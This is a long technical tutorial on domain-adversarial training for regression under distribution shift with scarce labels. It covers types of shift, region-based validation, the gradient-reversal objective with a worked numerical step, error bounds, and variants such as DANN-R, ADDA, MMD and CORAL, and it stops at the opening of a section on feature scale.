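# Domain-adversarial training for regression with few labels: how it works and whether it generalises to new regions of the input domain

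## Few labels and a different input distribution: the problem defined

Domain-adversarial training trains a neural network to work on inputs that differ from its training data. The network learns to predict an output and, at the same time, to represent its inputs so that a second network cannot distinguish the training data from the data the model will be used on. Researchers in computer vision developed the method for classification, which sorts inputs into categories. Engineers and scientists have since applied it to regression, where the output is a number, often with few measured outputs for training.

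Nuclear engineering has a typical case. Critical heat flux is the heating rate per unit of surface area at which boiling water stops cooling a wall properly and the wall temperature jumps. Experimenters have measured it mostly in round tubes, and the largest compilation holds nearly 25,000 measurements. Many research reactors, however, use plate-shaped fuel cooled by water flowing through thin rectangular channels. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 test runs for these channels, taken from a 1958 laboratory report.

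Formulas fitted to tubes do not transfer well to channels. On 60 channel runs, two widely used tube formulas missed by 16% and 20% on average, nearly always underpredicting. A formula derived from rectangular channels did worse, at 48%, so matching the geometry does not guarantee accuracy. The same difficulty arises with bundles of fuel rods in power reactors, for which too little public data exists to train a good dedicated model, according to *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026).

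### Source, target and support

A regression model is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a predicted number. In the heat-flux case $x$ consists of five quantities: hydraulic diameter (a measure of channel width), heated length, pressure, mass flux and the coolness of the water at the inlet. An input together with its measured output $y$ is a labelled point, and an input alone is an unlabelled one. The source is the distribution $p_S(x,y)$ that the labelled training data come from. The target is the distribution $p_T(x,y)$ that the model will face in use. With squared error as the loss, the quantity that matters is the target risk:

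$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\left[(y-h(x))^2\right]$$

Ordinary training lowers the average squared error on the source sample. Whether that also lowers $R_T$ depends on how the two distributions differ.

Source and target inputs can differ in their support, the region where a distribution has any probability. In the exact definition given by Chen and Xia (2026) in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If source inputs are spread evenly over 0 to 2 and target inputs over 1 to 3, the supports overlap from 1 to 2, and there are no source inputs in the rest of the target support, from 2 to 3.

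Overlap is harder to check with several inputs. The channel runs cover pressures of 4.1 to 13.8 megapascals and diameters of 2.4 to 4.7 millimetres, well within the tube ranges of 0.01 to 20 megapascals and 2 to 16 millimetres. The channel ranges for the other three inputs also fall within the tube ranges. But the support of the channel data may still extend outside that of the tube data, because the tube data may lack some combinations of pressure, length and flow that occur in the channel runs.

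### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Under covariate shift, the source and target inputs follow different distributions, but the relation from input to output stays the same. Suppose that $y=x^2$ everywhere, with source points at $x=1,2,3$ and target points at $x=3,4,5$. The best straight line through the source points is $4x-3.33$, which is never off by more than 0.67 on them. At $x=5$, however, it predicts 16.67, while the true value is 25. A quadratic model would have made no error, so the errors under covariate shift come from what the model has wrong, or has left undetermined, away from the source points.

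Conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs might be 1, 2 and 3 in both domains, while the outputs are 1, 4 and 9 in the source and 3, 6 and 11 in the target. A model that fits the source perfectly would then be 2 too low on every target input. Unlabelled target inputs do not reveal this shift, because they are identical to the source inputs.

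Label shift means that the outputs follow a different distribution, with another average or spread. In the strict version, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) calls prior shift, the distribution of inputs for a given output stays fixed. For example, suppose a thermometer reads one degree too high or too low with equal chance. In the source, true temperatures of 10 and 12 degrees are equally common, so the best estimate for a reading of 11 is 11. In the target, 12 degrees occurs three times as often as 10, so the best estimate for the same reading is 11.5. The relation from reading to temperature has changed even though the thermometer has not. This pattern is natural when the output causes the input, which *ReTaSA* (2024) identifies as one origin of label shift in regression.

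Real problems combine these kinds of shift. The channel data cover a narrower range of inputs than the tube data, and their measured heat fluxes reach only 7,772 kilowatts per square metre, compared with 16,339 in the tubes. Conditional shift is also likely. The five inputs do not include whether the wall is round or flat, or how many sides are heated (only two of four in the channels), so a tube and a channel with the same inputs can have different critical heat fluxes. The tube formulas' consistent underprediction is compatible with conditional shift but does not prove it.

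Chen and Xia point out that a source distribution fixes the relation from input to output only where the source has probability. Outside this support, the source relation can take any value without contradicting the distribution, so the usual measure of conditional shift, an average difference between the source and target relations over target inputs, has no definite value there. The claim that the relation stays the same beyond the source support is therefore an assumption about the physics or chemistry of the problem, and no amount of source data can test it.

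### What the scarcity leaves for training

"Few labels" covers several situations, and they leave quite different material to train on.

In one case, source labels are few and unlabelled target inputs are many. Engineering simulation is an example, because each output requires running a numerical solver, while an input is just a list of dimensions and material settings. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from four industrial simulations with between 512 and 5,000 runs each. The smallest set describes heat sinks on three-dimensional meshes that average 4.4 million nodes. A model receives inputs and outputs for one range of a design parameter, but only inputs for another range that does not overlap it. This combination of labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs is called unsupervised domain adaptation. There are then plenty of inputs for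 comparing the two domains, but few labels for learning to predict outputs. Large networks fitted to a few hundred points overfit, as *Semi-supervised Deep Transfer for Regression without Domain Alignment* (2025) warns, and there are no target labels with which to detect it.

The heat-flux problem is the opposite case, with many source labels and a few target labels. So is the prediction of bandgaps, the energy property that determines how a semiconductor behaves in a device. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a large database of computed bandgaps with a training set of 1,534 measured ones. The computed values are systematically low, so the same crystal has a different label in each domain, which is an example of conditional shift. Here the target labels can directly correct the relation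 between inputs and labels, and their inputs can also be used to compare the domains. If many unlabelled target inputs are also available, the setting is semi-supervised domain adaptation.

Sometimes labelled and unlabelled data are both scarce. *Stoichiometric cluster learning for few-shot property prediction of multi-ionic integrated energetic materials* (2026) uses only 25 materials. Withholding those that contain perchlorate, the largest family at its site in the crystal, leaves 8 materials to train on and 17 to predict. A flexible classifier can separate samples of 8 and 17 by memorising them, so we could learn little from its success about how the underlying distributions differ. Alignment has almost no data to use here, and the model has to rely mostly on prior knowledge.

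### Three meanings of "generalises"

A claim that a model generalises can refer to new points from the same region as the training data, to a target region whose unlabelled inputs were used in training (adaptation), or to a region from which training had no data (domain generalisation). The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes the last two in the same way, with domain generalisation allowing no access to any target sample.

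A test on new designs is still a test of adaptation if training included unlabelled inputs from the same region, such as a new range of sheet thicknesses. Standard domain-adversarial training needs target inputs, so its successes are evidence about adaptation and do not necessarily carry over to a region absent from the training inputs.

The usual way to test a regression model is to shuffle the data and set some aside. Shuffling makes the training and test sets two samples from one distribution, however varied the original collection was. Source and target are then equal by construction, and the test can only speak to the first meaning. (Even so, with few points in several dimensions the model may have to reach a little. Furlong and colleagues took care that their 60 test runs represented the training data, and 17 of them still fell outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest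 convex region that encloses them.)

Comparing several splits of the same dataset shows most clearly how much a random split can hide. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, predicted the formation energy of 9,024 layered compounds, each made of a host structure with another element inserted. The table gives the results of their conventional network, trained end to end.

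| What the test set contained | Root mean squared error (eV per atom) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection of compounds | 0.063 | 0.993 |
| Host structures absent from training | 0.120 | 0.955 |
| Formation energies outside the training range | 0.378 | 0.914 |

The error doubles on new hosts and grows sixfold outside the range of training energies, where the network's predictions stayed close to values in the training data. R², the share of variation in the output that a model explains, falls much less because the outputs in the more extreme test sets also vary more, so either number alone would mislead.

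The same effect is starker in mapping. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, predicted forest biomass in central Africa from satellite and environmental data. Their model explained 53% of the variation under random cross-validation, but only 14% when whole geographical clusters were held out. Its error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, compared with 82 for guessing the average. Biomass is correlated over distances of about 120 kilometres, so nearly every randomly chosen test pixel had close neighbours in the training set. A model that received only map coordinates did about as well as the one with satellite data. Small datasets need the same precaution. Mohamed, Sadek and Kandil (2026), in *Ensemble machine learning method for δ18O prediction in groundwater*, predicted oxygen isotopes from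 100 Egyptian groundwater samples. In addition to a random split, they used cross-validation that holds out whole blocks of longitude, so that less spatial information leaks from the training set into the test set.

Testing the second and third meanings therefore requires a region split, but a region split alone is not enough. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that each withheld a chemical or structural group, such as every compound containing one element. In one large database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out an element, and simple boosted trees did so in 68%. Most of the withheld materials lay in parts of the representation space that the training data already covered well. The tests with poor results, notably those for hydrogen, fluorine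 and oxygen, mostly involved materials outside those parts. *MOOD* (2026) found that highly symmetric crystals, when withheld as a group, were sometimes closer to the centre of the training data than a random subsample was. Predicting a withheld group can therefore still be interpolation, so a reported success means little until someone has checked where the group's inputs lie relative to the training data.

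### Alignment among the other responses

Domain-adversarial training is an alignment method. Such methods learn features that make source and target inputs look similar but still predict the output. Alignment is one of several ways to handle a shift in the input distribution, and each has different data requirements.

Reweighting keeps the inputs as they are and changes how much each source point counts. Under covariate shift the right weight is $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. If a region holds 10% of the source points and 40% of the target points, each source point in it counts four times. Computing these weights takes no labels, but *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) states the condition for the method to work: the target support must lie inside the source support. Where the source has no points, there is nothing to weight. Few labels add a further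 cost, since large weights on a handful of points leave the fit resting on that handful. (The same weights also have a use in validation, when target labels are missing.)

Fine-tuning trains a model on source data, then continues training it on target labels. Wang and colleagues found that with 10% of the measured bandgaps, models first trained on computed values clearly beat models trained from scratch, and that the advantage shrank as the amount of measured data grew. But on two withheld families, silicides and antimonides, the earlier training made predictions worse, possibly because the computed values are least accurate for those families.

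Theoretical results differ on how much a few target labels help. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that in the worst case they barely reduce the amount of source data a learner needs, unless there are enough of them to learn the target from directly. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives more favourable results for cases where the candidate models differ from a base model in only a few directions. The benefit depends mainly on how simple the shift is. In the example above, where every target output was 2 higher, a single label is enough for someone who knows that the offset is constant, but otherwise it gives the offset at only one point.

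The most direct remedy is to collect more labelled data from the target region. In Li and colleagues' hardest tests, enlarging the training set without entering the withheld region helped only slightly or did harm, whereas Sugiura and Mizoguchi saw substantial gains from adding examples of the kind of compound their model had failed on. Such data are expensive to collect, which makes unlabelled target inputs attractive. Alignment can use these inputs without any target labels, but it assumes that features which make the two domains look alike also preserve the relation to the output.

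## The adversarial objective and the error bound behind it

The standard network for domain-adversarial training has three parts. An encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, the features $z=g(x)$. A regressor $r$ turns the features into a predicted output, and a domain classifier $c$ turns the same features into a probability that the input came from the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call this design a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Their network has a label classifier in place of the regressor but is otherwise trained the same way. After training, predictions need only the encoder and the regressor, which together form the regression model $h(x)=r(g(x))$.

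### One training step

Each step starts with two small random samples: $n$ source points with their measured outputs, and $n$ target inputs without outputs. (Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128 images, half from each domain.) The encoder computes features for all $2n$ inputs. The regressor then predicts outputs for the source half, where there are labels to compare them with, and the regression loss is the mean squared error:

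$$L_y=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\left(y_i-r(z_i)\right)^2$$

The domain classifier receives the features from both halves. Every input has a domain label $d_i$, which is 0 for source and 1 for target. These labels are free, since we always know which dataset an input came from. The domain loss is the cross-entropy, meaning the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct domain:

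$$L_d=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i\in S\cup T}\left[d_i\ln c(z_i)+(1-d_i)\ln\left(1-c(z_i)\right)\right]$$

A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. The loss approaches 0 as the probabilities the classifier assigns to the correct labels approach 1.

With $\theta_g$, $\theta_r$ and $\theta_c$ for the parameters of the encoder, regressor and domain classifier, the training objective is

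$$\min_{\theta_g,\theta_r}\;\max_{\theta_c}\;\left[L_y-\lambda L_d\right]$$

The domain classifier affects only $L_d$, which has a minus sign in the objective, so maximising the objective over the classifier's parameters is ordinary training to minimise $L_d$. The encoder affects both terms. Training adjusts it to lower the regression loss and raise the domain loss, and the adaptation strength $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. A solution is a saddle point, where no change to the encoder and regressor alone lowers the objective, and no change to the domain classifier alone raises it.

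With a learning rate $\mu$, the three updates are

$$\theta_r\leftarrow\theta_r-\mu\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_r}$$

$$\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_c}$$

$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_g}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_g}\right)$$

The updates differ from ordinary gradient descent only in the minus sign inside the encoder's update. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn features that make the domains easier to separate. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier produces the minus sign. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, which carries gradients from the losses back to the parameters. Standard software can then train the network as a single model that minimises $L_y+L_d$.

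*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) put $\lambda$ inside the layer in this way. The formulas in the 2015 paper use a layer that only flips the sign and multiply the whole domain loss by $\lambda$, which would also slow down the classifier whenever $\lambda$ is small. In their image experiments, however, Ganin and colleagues kept the classifier's own weight at 1, so that it trained as fast as the label predictor. The procedure is then:

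```
for each training step:
    p   = fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1
    lam = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1

    xs, ys = n random source inputs and their outputs
    xt     = n random target inputs

    zs = encoder(xs)
    zt = encoder(xt)
    loss_y = mean((ys - regressor(zs))^2)

    z = zs followed by zt
    d = n zeros followed by n ones
    c = domain_classifier(reverse(z, lam))
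        # reverse: forward, returns z unchanged
        #          backward, multiplies the gradient by -lam
    loss_d = mean(-d * log(c) - (1 - d) * log(1 - c))

    compute the gradients of loss_y + loss_d
    subtract mu * gradient from every parameter
```

The second line of the loop is the schedule that Ganin and colleagues used to raise $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

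The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.85 after a quarter, and stays within 0.02 of 1 from the halfway point. At the beginning, the domain classifier is untrained and its gradients are mostly noise, so the schedule gives them little weight. The constant 10 in the schedule was not tuned. Smaller networks were trained with a fixed $\lambda$, chosen from nine values between 0.01 and 1.

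The final value $\lambda = 1$ has no special meaning in regression, because $L_y$ depends on the unit of the output. Expressing heat fluxes in kilowatts instead of megawatts multiplies the squared error by a million, and $\lambda$ would have to grow by the same factor to keep the balance. Scaling the outputs to unit variance before training removes this dependence.

### The same step with numbers

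Suppose the encoder combines two inputs into one feature, $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The input $x_2$ could be a code for the geometry, 0 for tubes and 2 for channels. The regressor is $r(z)=az$ and the domain classifier is $c(z)=\sigma(uz+b)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The batch contains one source point, with inputs $(1,0)$ and output 2, and one target point, with inputs $(1,2)$ and no output given. The parameters $w_1$, $w_2$, $a$ and $u$ start at 1 and $b$ starts at $-2$, with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.1$.

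The source feature is 1 and the target feature is 3. The regressor predicts 1 for the source point, so $L_y=(2-1)^2=1$. The classifier gives the source point a 27% probability of being a target input and the target point 73%, so $L_d=0.31$, well below the 0.69 it would get by guessing 50% for both.

For each input, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $uz+b$ is $c(z)-d$. The gradient for $w_2$ is therefore

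$$\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial w_2}=\frac{1}{2}\left[0.269\cdot 1\cdot 0+(0.731-1)\cdot 1\cdot 2\right]=-0.269$$

The other gradients follow in the same way.

| Parameter | Gradient of $L_y$ | Gradient of $L_d$ | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ (encoder) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $w_2$ (encoder) | 0 | −0.269 | 1 | 0.973 |
| $a$ (regressor) | −2 | none | 1 | 1.2 |
| $u$ (domain classifier) | none | −0.269 | 1 | 1.027 |
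| $b$ (domain classifier) | none | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With reversal, $w_2$ falls to 0.973, whereas without it $w_2$ would have risen to 1.027 and the two features would have moved further apart. The regression loss does not affect $w_2$, because $x_2$ is zero at the source point. Further steps push $w_2$ towards zero, or somewhat past it if the classifier adapts too slowly. At zero, both inputs have the same feature, so the classifier cannot distinguish them.

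If geometry has no effect on the output, this is the result we want. But if geometry does affect the output, the network now makes the same prediction for a tube and a channel that should have different ones, even though both losses are low.

### What the domain classifier measures

The domain loss has an exact interpretation when the classifier is as good as it can be. Hold the encoder fixed, and let $p_S(z)$ and $p_T(z)$ be the densities of the source and target features. With balanced batches, the contribution of a feature value $z$ to the expected loss is

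$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[p_S(z)\ln(1-c(z))+p_T(z)\ln c(z)\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c(z)$ to zero gives the best possible classifier, which outputs the share of target density at each point:

$$c^*(z)=\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)+p_T(z)}$$

Now write $m=(p_S+p_T)/2$ for the average of the two densities. Then $c^*=p_T/2m$ and $1-c^*=p_S/2m$. Putting these into the loss separates out a constant $\ln 2$:

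$$L_d^*=\ln 2-\left[\frac{1}{2}\int p_S\ln\frac{p_S}{m}\,dz+\frac{1}{2}\int p_T\ln\frac{p_T}{m}\,dz\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and $\ln 2$ when they do not overlap. For example, if a feature has only two possible values, with probabilities 80% and 20% in the source and 20% and 80% in the target, the best domain loss is 0.500 and the divergence is 0.193. An encoder that raises the loss of an optimal classifier therefore reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target features.

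In practice, the domain classifier has limited capacity and is trained one gradient step at a time, so its loss is at least as high as the optimal classifier's. A loss near 0.69 can mean either that the features are aligned or that the classifier is too weak or undertrained to tell the domains apart.

The opposite problem arises when the classifier separates the domains almost perfectly. The factor $c(z)-d$ is then close to zero for every input, so the encoder receives hardly any adversarial gradient. If the classifier in the example above had $u=5$ and $b=-10$, its probabilities would be 0.7% and 99.3%, and the gradient for $w_2$ would shrink from 0.269 to 0.033 in size, with the features unchanged. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) describes this vanishing gradient as a weakness of the gradient reversal objective. This is a problem for new input regions because the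 gradient is weakest where the domains are furthest apart. Ganin and colleagues point to a known remedy from image generation, replacing the encoder's adversarial gradient with the gradient of a loss that does not flatten out.

A separate check on alignment is the proxy A-distance. To compute it, Ganin and colleagues took the trained features, marked each as source or target, and split the collection randomly into two halves. They trained a series of linear classifiers on one half, measured their error on the other, and kept the lowest error $e$. The proxy A-distance is

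$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e)$$

An error of 50%, no better than chance, gives a distance of 0, and an error of 0 gives a distance of 2. In the two-value example, the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, so the distance is 1.2. Because the classifier is new and is tested on data it was not trained on, the check does not depend on how well the adversarial training went, but it does depend on the type of classifier. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intermingled source and target points that a linear classifier could not tell apart but a nonlinear one could separate fairly well. Source and target data also tend to be easier to separate when the feature lists are longer, and estimates from few samples are unreliable.

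### Why a small distance should help

The argument for alignment comes from a theorem about binary classification in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the fractions of source and target inputs that a model $h$ misclassifies, and let $H$ be the set of models under consideration. The theorem measures the distance between domains by how differently two models from $H$ can disagree with each other in the source and in the target:

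$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_S\left[h(x)\neq h'(x)\right]-\Pr_T\left[h(x)\neq h'(x)\right]\right|$$

Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)+\min_{h'\in H}\left[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

The last term is the joint error: the lowest total error that any one model in $H$ can reach on both domains. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as $\lambda$, but it has nothing to do with the adaptation strength.)

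The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest joint error.

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target.
2. By the definition of the distance, this rate of disagreement exceeds the rate in the source by at most $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$.
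3. In the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

Adding these pieces gives the bound. Step 2 needs no target labels because it compares two models with each other, not with the true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance.

The theorem holds for any kind of input, including the features an encoder produces, in which case the distance depends on the encoder. Ganin and colleagues built DANN on this idea, using an earlier version of the bound in which the distance measures how well a single model in $H$ can separate the domains. The proxy A-distance approximates this quantity. Ganin and colleagues add that the theory applies only if the domain classifier is at least as flexible as the label predictor. Otherwise, the label predictor could depend on a difference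 between the domains that the domain classifier cannot detect.

The bound explains why the method might work, but it does not guarantee that a trained network will have low target error. With 1,000 unlabelled points per domain, 95% confidence and a modestly flexible model class (a VC dimension of 10), the omitted sampling term alone is about 1.6, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Because the bound is only an upper limit, target error also need not rise and fall with the distance between domains. Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on product reviews, training on reviews of one type of product, such as books, and predicting the ratings of another. DANN's features had a lower proxy A-distance than those of an ordinary network. Its accuracy was higher in nine of the twelve pairings, by at most 2.2 percentage points, and lower in two. Features from a denoising autoencoder had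 a higher proxy A-distance than the raw reviews but still improved the predictions, which Ganin and colleagues admit seems to contradict the theory.

### From misclassification to squared error

Two classifiers either agree on an input or they do not. Two regression models nearly always differ, and the size of the difference matters. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore replaced the rate of disagreement with an average loss. Their discrepancy distance, for squared loss, is

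$$\mathrm{disc}(S,T)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\left|\mathbb{E}_S\left[(h(x)-h'(x))^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_T\left[(h(x)-h'(x))^2\right]\right|$$

The discrepancy measures how much more two candidate models' predictions can differ in one domain than in the other. If the loss counts misclassifications, the discrepancy equals half the distance in the Ben-David bound.

For lines through the origin, $h(x)=wx$ with $w$ between −1 and 1, the squared difference between two lines at $x$ is $(w-w')^2x^2$, so the discrepancy is $4\left|\mathbb{E}_S[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_T[x^2]\right|$. For source inputs 1, 2, 3 and target inputs 3, 4, 5 it is 48, because the same difference in slope changes predictions much more at larger inputs. If the target inputs are instead −1, −2, −3, the discrepancy is 0, because any two lines differ by the same amount at $-x$ as at $x$. A domain classifier would still separate these inputs perfectly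 by their sign, and domain-adversarial training would then alter the features to remove a difference that is harmless for this class of models.

Complete alignment brings the discrepancy of the features to zero, because identical distributions give identical averages. If alignment is incomplete and the squared difference between two models' predictions never exceeds $M$, the discrepancy is at most $M$ times the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any event. A best domain loss of 0.683, only 0.01 below chance, is compatible with a difference in probability of 0.14, and so with a discrepancy of up to $0.14M$. $M$ is 1 in classification, but in regression it is the square of the largest gap between two models' predictions, which can be far larger than the errors we care about.

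The general bound of Mansour and colleagues requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality: the loss between $a$ and $c$ may not exceed the loss between $a$ and $b$ plus the loss between $b$ and $c$. Squared loss violates this. Between 0 and 2 it is 4, but going through 1 gives only $1+1$. The root mean squared error does obey the inequality, and the three steps of the earlier proof then go through almost unchanged. With $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the mean squared errors on the two domains, the result is

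$$\sqrt{R_T(h)}\le\sqrt{R_S(h)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}(S,T)}+\min_{h'\in H}\left[\sqrt{R_S(h')}+\sqrt{R_T(h')}\right]$$

This has the same structure as the classification bound: source error, a distance between domains, and the joint error.

Mansour and colleagues prove a stronger bound for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions with a penalty on their complexity. If source and target follow the same relation at the source points, and the model class contains the true target relation, then at every point the loss of a model trained on the source differs from the loss of a model trained on labelled target data by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}}$. This result assumes features fixed in advance, so it does not cover a neural network that changes its features during training.

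### The joint error is unobserved and can rise

Domain-adversarial training acts on only part of the bound.

| Term in the bound | What training does to it | Measurable without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | The regression loss lowers it | Yes, on source points kept out of training |
| Distance between domains | The encoder lowers it through gradient reversal | Yes, from unlabelled inputs |
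| Joint error | Nothing in the objective controls it | No |

With few source labels, a low source error is less certain than the table suggests. The bound uses the error over the whole source distribution, and an overfitted network predicts well only on its training points.

With fixed features, the joint error is a property of the problem, and it is often reasonable to assume that it is small. For example, a chemist may be confident that some formula of moderate complexity describes both material classes. This assumption is no longer enough when the encoder is learned, because the joint error is then that of the best regressor on the current features, which change with every encoder update. In the worked example, a formula using both $x_1$ and the geometry code could have had zero joint error on the original inputs. Once the encoder has removed the geometry code, no regressor can recover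 it. If geometry affects the output, the joint error has gone up while the source error and the distance have gone down.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which perfect alignment raises the joint error from 0 to 1. They also trained DANN on pairs of handwritten-digit datasets. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences in how common each digit was in the two datasets. Someone without target labels could have measured only source accuracy, and so would have missed the decline.

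The domain classifier cannot prevent target features from aligning with source features that have different outputs, because it compares the two feature distributions as wholes. If the source features form a low-output cluster and a high-output cluster, a target cluster that belongs with the low one can land on the high one and the distributions can still match. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a similar criticism, that a single domain classifier makes no use of such multi-cluster structure. When clusters do align correctly, it is because both domains share a fairly smooth encoder, which tends to give similar inputs similar features. This constrains the alignment substantially for target regions close to the source, but only weakly for distant ones.

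### Variants

*A Novel Method For Designing Transferable Soft Sensors And Its Application* (Shahabadi Farahani, Nadali and colleagues, 2020) adapted DANN to regression and called the result DANN-R. Furlong and colleagues describe the main change as a regression output trained with mean squared error. The loss formula printed in the original paper is probably a misprint, because it takes the square root of the squared prediction minus the squared output, which has no real value when the prediction is smaller than the output. The strength $\lambda$ falls gradually during training, whereas Ganin and colleagues increased it.

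The test data came from five gas turbines at one power plant. The network predicted a turbine's power output from air temperature, humidity, inlet vane angle and fuel flow. Each turbine was in turn the unlabelled target, and the source was either one other turbine or all four others. The table gives the mean squared error on the target, averaged over the five turbines.

| Source | Without adaptation | With DANN-R |
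|---|---|---|
| One other turbine | 0.0197 | 0.0090 |
| Four other turbines | 0.0067 | 0.0049 |

DANN-R lowered the target error in all ten comparisons, though by only 6% to 16% for one turbine. Adding labelled data from three more turbines helped more than adaptation, since an ordinary network trained on four turbines had a lower average error than DANN-R trained on one. The shift was mild because all five machines are of the same class and operate in the same weather. The results support using the method to adapt between similar machines, but the comparisons did not test it outside the range of the source inputs.

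Other engineering fields use the same combination of losses. *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025) uses it to estimate material properties from radar signals. The survey *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) describes DANN as one of the two main families of adversarial methods for predicting the remaining life of aircraft engines.

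The other family is adversarial discriminative domain adaptation, or ADDA, which gives each domain its own encoder. In the first stage of training, a source encoder and a regressor learn from the labelled source data. In the second, the source encoder stays fixed while a separate target encoder learns to produce features that a domain classifier cannot distinguish from the source features. Target predictions then combine the target encoder with the regressor from the first stage. Adaptation cannot damage the source model, because its parameters no longer change. Furlong and colleagues report that ADDA beat DANN and two other methods in a set of image tests. But the target encoder never receives a gradient from the regression loss, so the second stage does not train its features to predict the output. The target encoder typically starts as a copy of the source encoder, and how well its features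 keep their relation to the output depends on how far it moves from that starting point.

Adversarial training can also use a different distance. *Adversarial Weighting for Domain Adaptation in Regression* (2020) lists methods that use the discrepancy or the Wasserstein distance (the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other). It also cites work that found the discrepancy better suited to regression than the distance behind DANN.

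Non-adversarial methods dispense with the domain classifier and add a formula for the distance directly to the regression loss. The most common one is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that is large when two feature vectors are similar:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\left[k(z_S,z_S')\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[k(z_T,z_T')\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(z_S,z_T)\right]$$

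Here $z_S$ and $z_S'$ are two independent source features, and $z_T$ and $z_T'$ are two independent target features. MMD is zero if features are as similar across domains as they are within them. With the simplest kernel, the inner product, MMD is the distance between the two average feature vectors and ignores any other difference between the distributions. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, but its gradient becomes very small when the domains lie many kernel widths apart, so it only partly avoids the vanishing signal.

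CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices of the features, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For $k$ features with covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, its usual form in neural networks is

$$L_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4k^2}\left\lVert C_S-C_T\right\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars denote the sum of squared entries. CORAL is cheap and has no kernel to choose, but it cannot detect a shift that adds the same constant to every target feature, because this leaves the covariances unchanged. MMD and CORAL both avoid the saddle point, which makes training steadier. Like DANN, they compare only the distributions of the features, so they have no more control over the joint error than the domain classifier does.

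## Why aligning features is harder when the output is a number

Alignment methods such as DANN, MMD and CORAL need only a different loss to work with regression, but they have often improved regression less than classification. The usual explanations are that regressors are sensitive to the scale of their features and that regression features vary in very few directions.

### A regressor's output moves with the scale of its features

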